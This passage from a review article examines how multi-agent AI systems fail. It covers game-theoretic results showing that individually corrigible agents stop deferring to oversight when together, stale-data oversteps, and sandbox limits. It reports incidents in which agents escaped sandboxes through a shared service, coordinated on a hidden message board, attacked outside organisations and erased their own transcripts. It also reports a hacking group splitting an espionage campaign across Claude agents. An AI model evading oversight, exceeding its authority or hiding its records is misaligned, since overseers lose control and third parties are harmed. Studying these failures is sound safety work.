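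Akkil and colleagues ran each setup "several times", without giving the number, and report one representative run for each. They found that each town's general character was consistent across runs, though the figures varied. They make no statistical claims. The large differences between towns are therefore more believable than the small change in the Claude agents. They also chose cheap versions of the models, so flagship versions might behave differently.

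According to the news site Verdict, the researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds agent systems for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue that safeguards inside a model will never be enough and that agents need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. The company has an obvious business interest in that conclusion. It has released the prompts and logs, so others can at least check the runs it chose to report.

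### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

The experiments don't show whether better agents would avoid these failures, but there is a mathematical result for one kind of good behaviour. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are corrigible on their own can stop being corrigible when they are together.

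They start with a single agent that can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount *u* to the agent and the person alike, and switching off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know *u*. It has a belief about it in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person does know *u* but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

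e<sup>u/β</sup> / (e<sup>u/β</sup> + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting helps the agent because the person will usually block a harmful action, and it costs something because the person may also block a good one. The agent prefers to wait, or at least doesn't mind waiting, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent defers when it is uncertain, and otherwise acts or switches itself off. If σ and β are both 1, it defers when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

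Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same company. A marketing manager can approve or cancel each campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects a value of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each would wait for the manager if the other were switched off.

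The table shows each agent's expected gain, with agent 1's first. It omits switching off because that is never the best choice for either agent.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 can raise its expected gain from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without asking. If it does, agent 2 does better to launch too, for 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 then has no reason to return to waiting, which would give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both launching is the only stable outcome if each agent settles on one choice, even though, by their own estimates, both would be better off if both waited.

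Each agent launches because it expects the other campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run only that one. Their disagreement has made deferring less attractive, but neither agent has become hostile to oversight.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group, however many there are, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Two campaigns with separate budgets and customers would meet this condition. But small departures from it break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 behaves as if its mean were 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, and stops waiting once the other has launched.

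The theorem assumes that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, have fixed beliefs, know each other's beliefs, and maximize expected value. Language-model agents don't reliably maximize expected value, and in the migration experiment many of them talked to each other and called in a person. The advertising example also depends on a strong disagreement. By the paper's formula, if the means were 0.2 and −0.2 or closer to zero, each agent would rather wait even if it knew the other was going to act. So the interaction narrows the range in which the agents defer but doesn't eliminate it.

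Trust can matter as much as the agents' beliefs about value. An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues has two countries, each with an AI system that can respond to a cyberattack at once or wait for its government. Each side gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so if each expects the other to act, both act and get half of what they would have got by waiting. Unlike in the advertising case, a believable assurance that the other side will wait would be enough to keep both systems under control.

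### Does "emergent" just mean untested?

Researchers call group behaviour like this *emergent*, a word that arguably makes a gap in testing sound like a law of nature. Most of the failures above would have appeared in a small trial of the agents together. One multiplication is enough to predict the booksellers' spiral, running several copies of an agent for a few minutes would probably have flooded the job queue, and anyone who read the three migration orders side by side would have expected trouble. Anderson writes of the real incidents of 2025 and 2026 that "None of this was unanticipated", citing warnings by Hammond and colleagues.

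Emergence World gives the complaint more support. The towns' crime records diverged within the first week, and each town's general character was much the same when the researchers reran it. A group's behavior may therefore be fairly easy to predict from its first few days, even if it is hard to predict from its members.

The word is still useful if it means something that no test of single agents could reveal. The advertising agents are the strictest case. Each waits for the manager when it is alone, so a tester who examined them one at a time, however carefully, would be right to pass both.

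Testing agents together also has limits. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 120 trios, even if their instructions stay the same. Agents running the same model can also behave very differently within one group, as the Gemini agents did.

Testers may not know which agents are interacting. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created. Someone who tested each run separately would have left out the other agents involved.

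People can exploit the same blind spot deliberately. Anderson also describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents to carry out. Anyone checking a single piece would probably have found little wrong with it.

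## How fresh real-world data adds to the risk

Even when testers know which agents will interact, they must also choose the data those agents see. In most tests, the files, web pages and records change only when an agent changes them. In real work, prices move, colleagues edit documents, companies redesign their websites and managers withdraw approvals. Live data adds to coordination risk in four ways: the world can change while an agent reasons, agents can use copies of the same data from different times, conditions can differ from those tested, and the results of one agent's actions can become part of the data another agent uses.

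### The world changes while an agent reasons

An agent's reasoning takes far longer than its actions. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), conventional training hides this delay because the training environment doesn't change until the agent acts. That suits most coding tasks, but a live web page or a shared queue can change while the agent is reasoning.

Security engineers call the resulting weakness *time of check to time of use*. A program checks that something is true, then acts after it has stopped being true. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found it widespread among ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an agent may choose a spot to click to continue reading, and an advertisement may load over that spot before the click happens.

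Because of this delay, an agent can exceed its limits even if it was within them when it checked. Suppose a principal tells an agent to buy a part if it costs less than $50. The agent sees a price of $48, reasons about delivery options, and presses the buy button after the price has risen to $53. The button looks the same, so the agent has no sign that it is about to spend more than allowed. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that watches the page while the agent plans and checks it again just before the action. If something relevant has changed, the program cancels the action and tells the user. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but does not eliminate it because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page.

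Approvals go out of date too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes its only approval. The files haven't changed, so a check on them passes and the release goes out. The release was within the agent's task when the agent planned it, but had become an overstep by the time it acted.

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks of this kind, with instructions that stated the authorisation rule. When nothing alerted them to a change, all five usually finished the job with unauthorised effects, even where they could have looked up the change. When a notice arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all such effects, while the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Many of these oversteps therefore came from missing information.

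Rechecking authority just before an agent acts also works, and it doesn't depend on the model. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a system that didn't recheck authority let through all 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated permission. A system that rechecked before each sensitive operation blocked all 112 and still allowed legitimate work in every case tested. It is less clear how much of the wider problem this would solve. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 flaws that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In 5 of them, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, so fresher data would not have helped.

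### Agents hold snapshots of different ages

Agents that share a source of information may have read it at different times. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives an example in which four agents repair a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each agent writes its own document, and all four read a shared description of the database. The two agents responsible for a conversion script and test data read version 3, which specifies the database program PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite to make its own testing easier. The first two finish work that is internally consistent but describes the wrong database, and no agent gets an error message.

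Khan describes the shared document as read-only, so the third agent's edit looks like an overstep as well. The example then fits the central case of coordination failure, and the difference in age between the agents' copies hides it. If all four agents had read the description after the edit, they would at least have agreed with one another.

Agents also inherit old information through memory. In Nakayashiki (2026), *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, an agent receives six one-line notes from earlier work and can check the sources of only two before it acts. One note prohibits reusing a discount, but a later record has withdrawn that prohibition. Agents looked up that note's source in only about a fifth of episodes, and they followed the prohibition in about three-quarters of the episodes where it no longer applied. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that note's source, the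 number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

The outdated note made these agents too cautious, so they did not do something they were now allowed to do. The opposite case, where someone adds a prohibition after the agent's notes were written, would lead to oversteps, but the experiment did not include it. Telling agents the date of the latest source record did little to change which notes they checked.

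### Conditions outside the tests

Live systems also change in ways that no tester prepared the agent for. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) measured this with agents that had learned reusable procedures for software project, online shopping and publishing websites. The tasks, 355 in all, stayed the same, and the websites could still do everything the tasks required. The agents succeeded in 41% of attempts on unmodified sites, 35% when the researchers altered the layout and underlying page structure, and 19% when pop-up windows got in the way.

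Chen and colleagues did not count oversteps, but task failures could plausibly lead to them. In the earlier experiment on tool privileges, agents turned to more powerful tools after the ordinary ones had failed. A redesigned website could have the same effect. An agent that can't find the button for editing its own order might use an administrator's page that shows everybody's orders.

In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied changes that are harder to see. Their agents explored a business system with 25 hidden rules, such as one that recalculates a line's total when somebody changes the quantity, and wrote down the rules they inferred. The researchers then modified one rule, added another and removed a third without announcing the changes. Agents built on three different models all learned the modified and added rules,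 but none dropped the removed one.

The agents had enough evidence to detect the removal. Each one edited the fields that used to trigger the removed rule and saw that nothing happened, and one of them did this eight times. Mishra and colleagues explain that an unexpected value prompts an agent to look for an explanation, whereas a missing effect is easy to overlook. Agents that started again from scratch predicted the system's behaviour better after the removal but much worse after the addition, because they had to rediscover all the other rules.

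The removed rule recalculated the total, and without it two agents could fail together even if each keeps to its task. Suppose agent A reduces an order from ten items to two and relies on the system to update the total. The total doesn't change, so agent B, whose job is to pay it, pays for ten items. B was never prepared for a total that doesn't match the quantity ordered.

### One agent's actions become another's data

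In *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two agents interfere with each other on a live computer cluster in about eight seconds. A faulty update has left several services running a bad *image*, the packaged copy of a program that the cluster runs. Agent A has to find and repair every affected service. Agent B has to prepare a trial copy, or *canary*, of a service called geo. The canary must use the same image as geo and will receive a small share of real traffic at the next release.

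| Seconds | What happens | What each agent now relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image, including geo | A: three services need repair |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | B: the bad image is the one to copy |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with the bad image | A's list does not include the canary |
| 8.2 | A repairs geo and the other two services | B still has geo's old image in its context |

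Both agents report success, but the canary is still on the bad image when the release sends customers to it. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this. If A had finished before B began, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. Dividing up the files or services in advance would not have helped, because the agents never wrote to the same object.

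Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have acted no differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That is true of the steps in the table, but A's final check listed the canary, and A decided it was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. A more careful agent might have told someone about the canary, though repairing it without asking could have been an overstep, since it was B's work. The fault therefore survived partly because A kept to its own task scope.

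Messages can go out of date in the same way. Yang and colleagues describe a group in which agent A sends everyone a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. If the correction gave part of C's work to another agent, C is now overstepping by following instructions that were valid when it read them.

### How likely is a stale view?

A simple model shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose *n* agents share some data and each changes the part that matters at an average rate of *m* changes per minute. One agent reads the data, reasons for *t* minutes and acts. If changes come at random, the chance that one particular peer makes no change in that time is e<sup>−mt</sup>. There are *n* − 1 peers, so the chance that none of them makes a change is e<sup>−(n−1)mt</sup>, and the chance that the agent acts on a stale view is

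1 − e<sup>−(n−1)mt</sup>.

If each agent makes one change every ten minutes, *m* is 0.1. With one minute of reasoning, the chance is 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 9.5%, for two agents and 1 − e<sup>−0.9</sup>, or 59%, for ten. The table shows how the length of the reasoning affects the result.

| Agents sharing the data | 10 seconds of reasoning | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 9.5% | 39% |
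| 5 | 6.4% | 33% | 86% |
| 10 | 14% | 59% | 99% |

The formula assumes that agents make changes independently, at a steady average rate, and that the agent read the data immediately before it began to reason. In practice, agents often start together and reach the same stage at about the same time, so their changes come in bursts. The formula then overstates the risk in quiet periods and understates it in busy ones. It also counts only changes to things another agent depends on. Adding a line to a log file usually doesn't count, even if other agents have read the file. For agents that work on separate material, *m* may be close to zero.

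Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use the same mathematics for any fact that changes at a constant rate. They divide the age of the information into the time from the last check to the decision and the time from the decision to the action. Suppose the two agents in the table work from a copy already five minutes old when one of them starts its minute of reasoning. The total age is then six minutes, and the chance of a stale view is 45%. Reading the data afresh cuts that chance to 9.5%. The chance can't go lower unless the agent decides faster or learns of changes after it has started, a limit that Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling.

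In one example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for a 20:30 booking, and at 18:40 the power company announces that it will cut power to the district that evening. No check at 13:05 could have revealed this. In one set of 75 simulated decisions, three models that had perfect information at the start and no later news were right in 36% of cases, exactly the proportion of decisions that didn't need to change. Across all the tests, models changed their decisions in 91% to 100% of cases once the decisive news reached them.

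### Locks, version checks and notices

Database engineers have dealt with such conflicts for decades and call this work *concurrency control*. The usual goal is a result the agents could also have produced by working one after another in some order. Engineers have two classic ways to achieve this, and agents make a third possible.

With a lock, an agent reserves a record before using it, and other agents wait. Locks suit databases, where an operation takes a tiny fraction of a second. An agent may reason for minutes while holding a lock, and because agents tend to read whole folders before they start, they lock far more than they need. Two agents can also block each other, each waiting for the other's lock (a *deadlock*), and the system then has to cancel one agent's work.

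A version check lets agents work without waiting for each other. When an agent tries to save its changes, the system compares the versions it read with the current ones and rejects the changes if any version is out of date. In Khan's example, the agent writing the conversion script would get an error, read the new database description and start again. This discards its earlier reasoning, which may have taken several minutes of paid computing. The system also needs somewhere to hold the changes until the check is complete. For code, each agent can work in a separate copy of the files, but nobody can make a private copy of a live cluster.

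With change notices, the system tells an agent that something it read has changed. The agent then judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part, which ordinary programs can't do. In the canary case, B would learn that A had replaced geo's image and would then correct one setting. The drawback is that the system now depends on the agent's judgement.

Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under each method.

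| Method | Time | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Version checks | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Change notices | 32.8 s | Yes |

With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the system restarted B after A finished. With version checks, B lost about 32 seconds of work. With notices, B repaired the canary 6.4 seconds after A's change.

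The canary was one of ten task pairs that the researchers chose or built to make the agents collide, and they ran each pair ten times per method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks were 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, and version checks were slower than that and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Notices were 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens, and their correctness was within 5% of the one-after-another runs. The gap came from five runs out of a hundred in which an agent received a notice and wrongly decided it didn't matter. All the runs used one inexpensive model, so stronger models may do better. Locks and version checks would also have less overhead in everyday work, where collisions are less frequent.

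Notices can also trap agents in an endless loop. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 16. Agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B must set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 16 and write 8. Each then receives a notice that the other number has changed, so both write 4, then 2, and they never stop. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notices only from higher to lower. If A ranks higher, it writes 8 and is finished. B learns that *x* is 8 and changes *y* to 4, which gives the same result as if the agents had worked one after the other.

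The system also needs a way to undo each change, prepared before the change happens. Payments and emails to customers can't be undone, so the system holds them back until every higher-ranked agent has finished. It must also track what each action reads and changes. An agent with unrestricted access to a command line could change things without the system recording it, so the agents in these tests worked only through registered tools.

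Khan's version checks show how much depends on such records. In a test in which agents planned data-processing systems, 590 of 639 contributions saved without the checks relied on an outdated view of the shared material, compared with none of 638 saved with them. But the software could observe only reads that passed through it, and on Khan's main workload it observed about 26% of reads at any single step. When all the agents wrote in the same document, the checks also made contradictions more common. They preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones, so every finished document contradicted itself. Without the checks, 85.6% did, because later agents had overwritten some of the conflicting text.

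Yang and colleagues conclude that the choice between locks and version checks depends on how often agents collide and how much work a restart wastes. They recommend telling a rejected agent what conflicted and with whom, so that it can do something other than retry. More broadly, they argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are really concurrency problems. As part of their evidence, they cite Cemri and colleagues' finding that about a third of failures arose between agents, and they trace these failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. But some of those agents had withheld information, which no lock would fix, so a third is better read as an upper limit on the share caused by concurrency.

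### Correcting what an agent has already read

Locks and version checks protect the shared record, but an agent's context can still hold the old text. In an example from Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of $100 or more. Somebody then lowers the minimum to $50. When asked later about a $60 order, the agent answers that the customer must pay for shipping, because its context still contains the old minimum.

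A system called Concord links each passage in an agent's context to the file it came from. When the file changes, Concord replaces the passage if the change is small. Otherwise, it removes the passage and makes the agent read the file again. The test had 40 questions that the agent had to answer from a folder of documents. The documents first contained a false detail, which the test program replaced with the true one immediately after the agent read it. The table shows how many of the 40 answers were right.

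| Help the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool that showed old and new text, which the agent had to consult | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When GLM 5.2 received an alert that gave only the file's name, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases if it reread the file and in 2 of 8 if it didn't. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the notice included the new value, and agents handled it correctly in 95 of 100 runs. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but a notice probably works better if it includes the new fact. Delivering the notice sooner may also help. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), models from the Qwen family took in a correction while they were still reasoning, though less reliably the later it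 came.

Concord's perfect score comes from a small test of one kind of change in local files. The system detected only edits made through its own editing tool. It also doesn't update anything the agent has already derived from the old text. A summary or plan written before the change would keep the outdated information, and a handoff would pass it on to the next agent. Liu and colleagues describe this as a harder problem for later work.

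### Does fresher data make things worse?

Despite these risks, most of the evidence suggests that agents are less safe with fixed data. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that shared 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Each agent received updates on only its own share and had to learn the rest from the others. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing. Those that accepted newer answers did much better, although their accuracy varied more while updates spread between them.

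In most of the cases above, the harm came from agents having data of different ages or from conditions nobody had tested. Khan's agents conflicted because one had newer information than the others, and the agents in the business system had current data but couldn't interpret it. Stale data is sometimes harmless. In 600 runs in which each of Khan's agents wrote its own document, the results were equally coherent with fresh or stale shared material.

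Still, fresher data can hurt, because weaker models can overreact to news that doesn't affect them. When Merimi and colleagues sent every new item to the model Qwen3-235B, it made the right decision in 78.7% of cases, compared with 92.0% when a filter chose the items for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol performed about the same either way. Even sending every item was far better than sending no news, which left all three models at 36%.

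Fresh data can also speed up a feedback loop. The two booksellers' programs each had the other's correct current price. If each updated once a day, a $100 book would take nearly six weeks to pass a million dollars. With hourly updates, it would take less than two days. The agents that kept halving each other's numbers had the same problem, because each accurate, prompt notice caused another change.

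It is unknown whether fresher data makes agents overstep against each other more or less often, because no published experiment seems to have varied the freshness of agents' data while counting such oversteps. Emergence World connected its simulated towns to a live news feed but had no towns without one for comparison. The closest study, by Santos-Grueiro, varied whether agents heard about a change and counted unauthorised effects, but the limit came from an owner's approval, not from another agent's claim to the work. Related questions have also received little study. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of research on the security of coding agents, found only two papers on the delay between checking and acting. In another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 72 of 435 works dealt with what an agent has authority to do.

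Kanchi's shared build system would suit such an experiment. A researcher could delay each agent's view of the queue by a set number of rounds and count how often one cancels the other's jobs. The result is hard to predict. An agent with an old view might cancel a job that is no longer in its way, but an agent with a current view, rewarded for beating its peer, would see exactly when the peer was about to finish and could cancel its job then.

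## What sandboxes contain and what they let through

Researchers would run an experiment like that in a *sandbox*, which limits the files, networks, credentials and systems an agent can reach. Companies also use sandboxes to limit the damage their agents can do. A sandbox doesn't depend on an agent's judgement, so it works the same way whether an agent oversteps because of a vague instruction, a reward for finishing or a peer's bad example. But agents that work together have to share some resources, and a sandbox does little to protect those.

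### What a sandbox restricts

When an agent issues a command, the harness runs it inside the sandbox. If the command tries to open a file or connect to a website, the operating system checks the attempt against fixed limits and blocks the attempt if it exceeds them. The model then gets an error message and has to try something else or stop.

File limits usually confine an agent's changes to one project folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this as the typical setting for Codex, its coding agent, on a user's own computer. OpenAI says the limits apply to every program Codex starts as well as to its built-in editing tools. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't change a file with the editing tool could write a short script to do it.

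Codex also has no network access by default, so it can't send private files to an outside service or change a live system. Developers can protect passwords and access keys by keeping them outside the sandbox, where a separate program makes approved requests for the agent. The agent can then use a service but can't copy the key or give it to another agent. Limits on memory and running time stop one agent's runaway program from slowing everyone else's work. A time limit would have ended the two endless file-watching programs that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*.

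OpenAI pairs Codex's sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, with an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask. Users can approve an action once or approve all actions of that type, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Approving a whole type reduces interruptions but also covers later cases that the user hasn't seen.

An agent can still do a lot of harm inside a sandbox. A sandbox would not have stopped the agent that deleted all five files when asked to tidy a folder, because the only copy of the passwords was in that folder. Sandboxes have the same weakness with shared services. In Kanchi's build system, agent A must connect to release its own work, and a sandbox that allows the connection also lets A cancel B's jobs.

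### One workspace or several

A team of agents can share one sandbox or have one each. In a shared one, each agent sees the others' changes immediately but can also overwrite their work. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the work under test. Programmers commonly avoid these problems with *worktrees*, separate working folders linked to one code repository, which keep an agent's unfinished edits invisible to the others until it submits them.

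Worktrees give each agent a separate copy of the code, but the agents still share databases, network ports and outside services unless somebody separates those too. Suppose two agents test their code on the same database, and one empties a table before each test. The other agent's tests can then fail even though its code is correct.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, measured how much separate workspaces help. A manager agent worked out which parts of a job depended on others and assigned the parts to engineer agents. In one version, each engineer had its own worktree, tested its work, submitted it for merging and fixed any conflicts it caused. In the other, the engineers shared a workspace and were told to edit different files. The table shows average scores in percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. PaperBench asks agents to write the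 code behind a research paper, and Commit0-Lite asks them to write software libraries.

| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Team in a shared workspace | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Team with separate workspaces | 63.3 | 59.1 |

Instructions alone helped somewhat on Commit0-Lite, where the files and their dependencies are explicit. On PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the structure from the paper, the team in a shared workspace did slightly worse than a single agent. Separate workspaces helped on both benchmarks.

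Compared with one agent, a team with separate workspaces cost roughly twice as much on PaperBench and more than four times as much on Commit0-Lite. The team also took 15% longer on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, because submissions were merged and tested one at a time. Extra spending doesn't seem to explain the better scores, since doubling a single agent's step limit barely helped and sometimes hurt. Geng and Neubig's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points come from MiniMax 2.5, which did badly alone. Sonnet 4.5 gained about 6 points on each benchmark.

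Isolating agents well doesn't make up for dividing the work badly. On one library, the same kind of team passed 8.7% of the tests in one run and 34.3% in another. In the better run, the manager had assigned an engineer to a file that much of the library depended on, while in the worse run nobody worked on that file. On Commit0-Lite, adding engineers improved results up to a team of four, but eight engineers did worse.

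### The work still has to fit together

Separate workspaces postpone collisions until somebody merges the results. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents working without a manager to divide the work. They built 155 pairs of coding requests, each from two imagined developers who send their own agents to the same codebase.

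In "contradictory" pairs, both requests require changes to the same lines. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capitalization and the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. One command can do both, but each agent replaces the old sorting command with its own version. In "complementary" pairs, the two agents' code has to work together. One agent may write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

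The table shows how often, in percent, Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. When agents worked at the same time, the researchers tried three ways of merging their work and counted a success if any of the three methods worked.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
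| Two at once, told that a peer exists | 26 | 60 |
| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 20 | 63 |

Working in turn cost about the same as working separately and recovered much of the loss. Six combinations of cheaper models and harnesses showed the same pattern. But taking turns is impractical for hundreds of agents, because each would have to wait for all the others. Messages helped little. The best messaging setup reached 32% on contradictory pairs, at more than twice the cost of a single agent. Passing your own tests is a weak guarantee about a shared result, since even agents that could run the tests for their own request succeeded jointly in only 38% of contradictory pairs, against 98% for one agent with all the tests.

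Merging exposed some failures better than others. In 58% of the failed contradictory cases, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination worked, and nearly all of these produced a conflict that the version-control software reported. In 53% of the failed complementary cases, the code merged without a conflict and then failed because the two halves used different names or forms of data. So a successful merge is weak evidence that two agents understood each other.

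When agents worked in turn instead, the second could undo the first one's work, and it did so in 23% of contradictory handoffs. The first developer's request then survived in only 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the second agent left the work alone. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents took the earlier edits for mistaken attempts at their own request and replaced them. A history shows who changed a line but not that another developer asked for the change, so it is a poor substitute for a record of assignments.

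These results are compatible with Geng and Neubig's, whose manager divided each job to avoid overlaps. Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose requests that interfere, so the 16% is not an estimate for everyday work. Separate workspaces seem to work well when someone who understands the whole job has divided it, but agents that belong to strangers usually have no one to do that.

### A container is not the same as a test

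A sandbox for containment should make an agent's worst action harmless, while one for testing should resemble the outside world closely enough to show what the agent will do after release. These aims conflict because keeping out live websites and other people's agents makes the sandbox safer but means the tester learns less.

Suppose a company tests a purchasing agent on a stored copy of a supplier's website, and the agent buys the right parts at the right prices a thousand times. Prices in the copy never change, so the test hasn't shown what the agent does when a price rises while it is reasoning. The agent also hasn't met a supplier's agent that bargains or gives false information. The company can add simulated strangers, but these will run on models it chose and follow instructions it wrote. Few developers publish even this kind of test. Anderson found in August 2026 that, apart from some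 basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the reports laboratories publish with new models contained only one multi-agent evaluation, a simulated vending business.

Testers can also mistakenly believe that a sandbox is isolated. This happened in the four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner had built the tests involved in all four incidents.

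Anthropic ran the tests on machines with no access to its own sensitive systems or customer data. The container therefore protected Anthropic but not other organisations. Anthropic has since added a program that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and that stops the task and alerts a person when it detects either.

### Agents that shared one service

A more serious failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of its test agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes. They had no internet access and no approved way to communicate with each other, but they all used the same internal service to install software.

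In May, an agent left a note in that service asking the others for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this, and the service became a message board. The agents also found weaknesses in the service that let them reach the internet, and told each other about them. Their activity knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board. The staff leading the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

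Three people from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports from their findings that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents also found ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, which is a reason to keep an agent's records where it can't reach them.

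The separate sandboxes were designed for agents that don't cooperate. That assumption held for each agent until it found the message board. After that, one agent's discovery could change what all the others could do. Several weeks of warnings made little difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a security alert on 27 June led on-call staff to the board, and that they decided the test didn't need to stop.

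Agents also posted requests on the board that none of them had authority to make. One agent paused after reasoning that its task did not cover an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to block the transfer of private data. The group was also badly coordinated in places. One agent complained in a post that a peer's programs were holding up its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

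OpenAI identified impossible tasks as a major cause. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. The models also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a later test, using ChatGPT's instructions and harness made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from public products, but a weaker defence of the sandbox, which should hold even when a model misbehaves.

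OpenAI is now building more isolated sandboxes and separating its networks, so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself give an agent access to the internet or another internal network. It also monitors the models' written reasoning during such tests, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What an agent can reach and what it has been told

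The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident even though its sandbox worked. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

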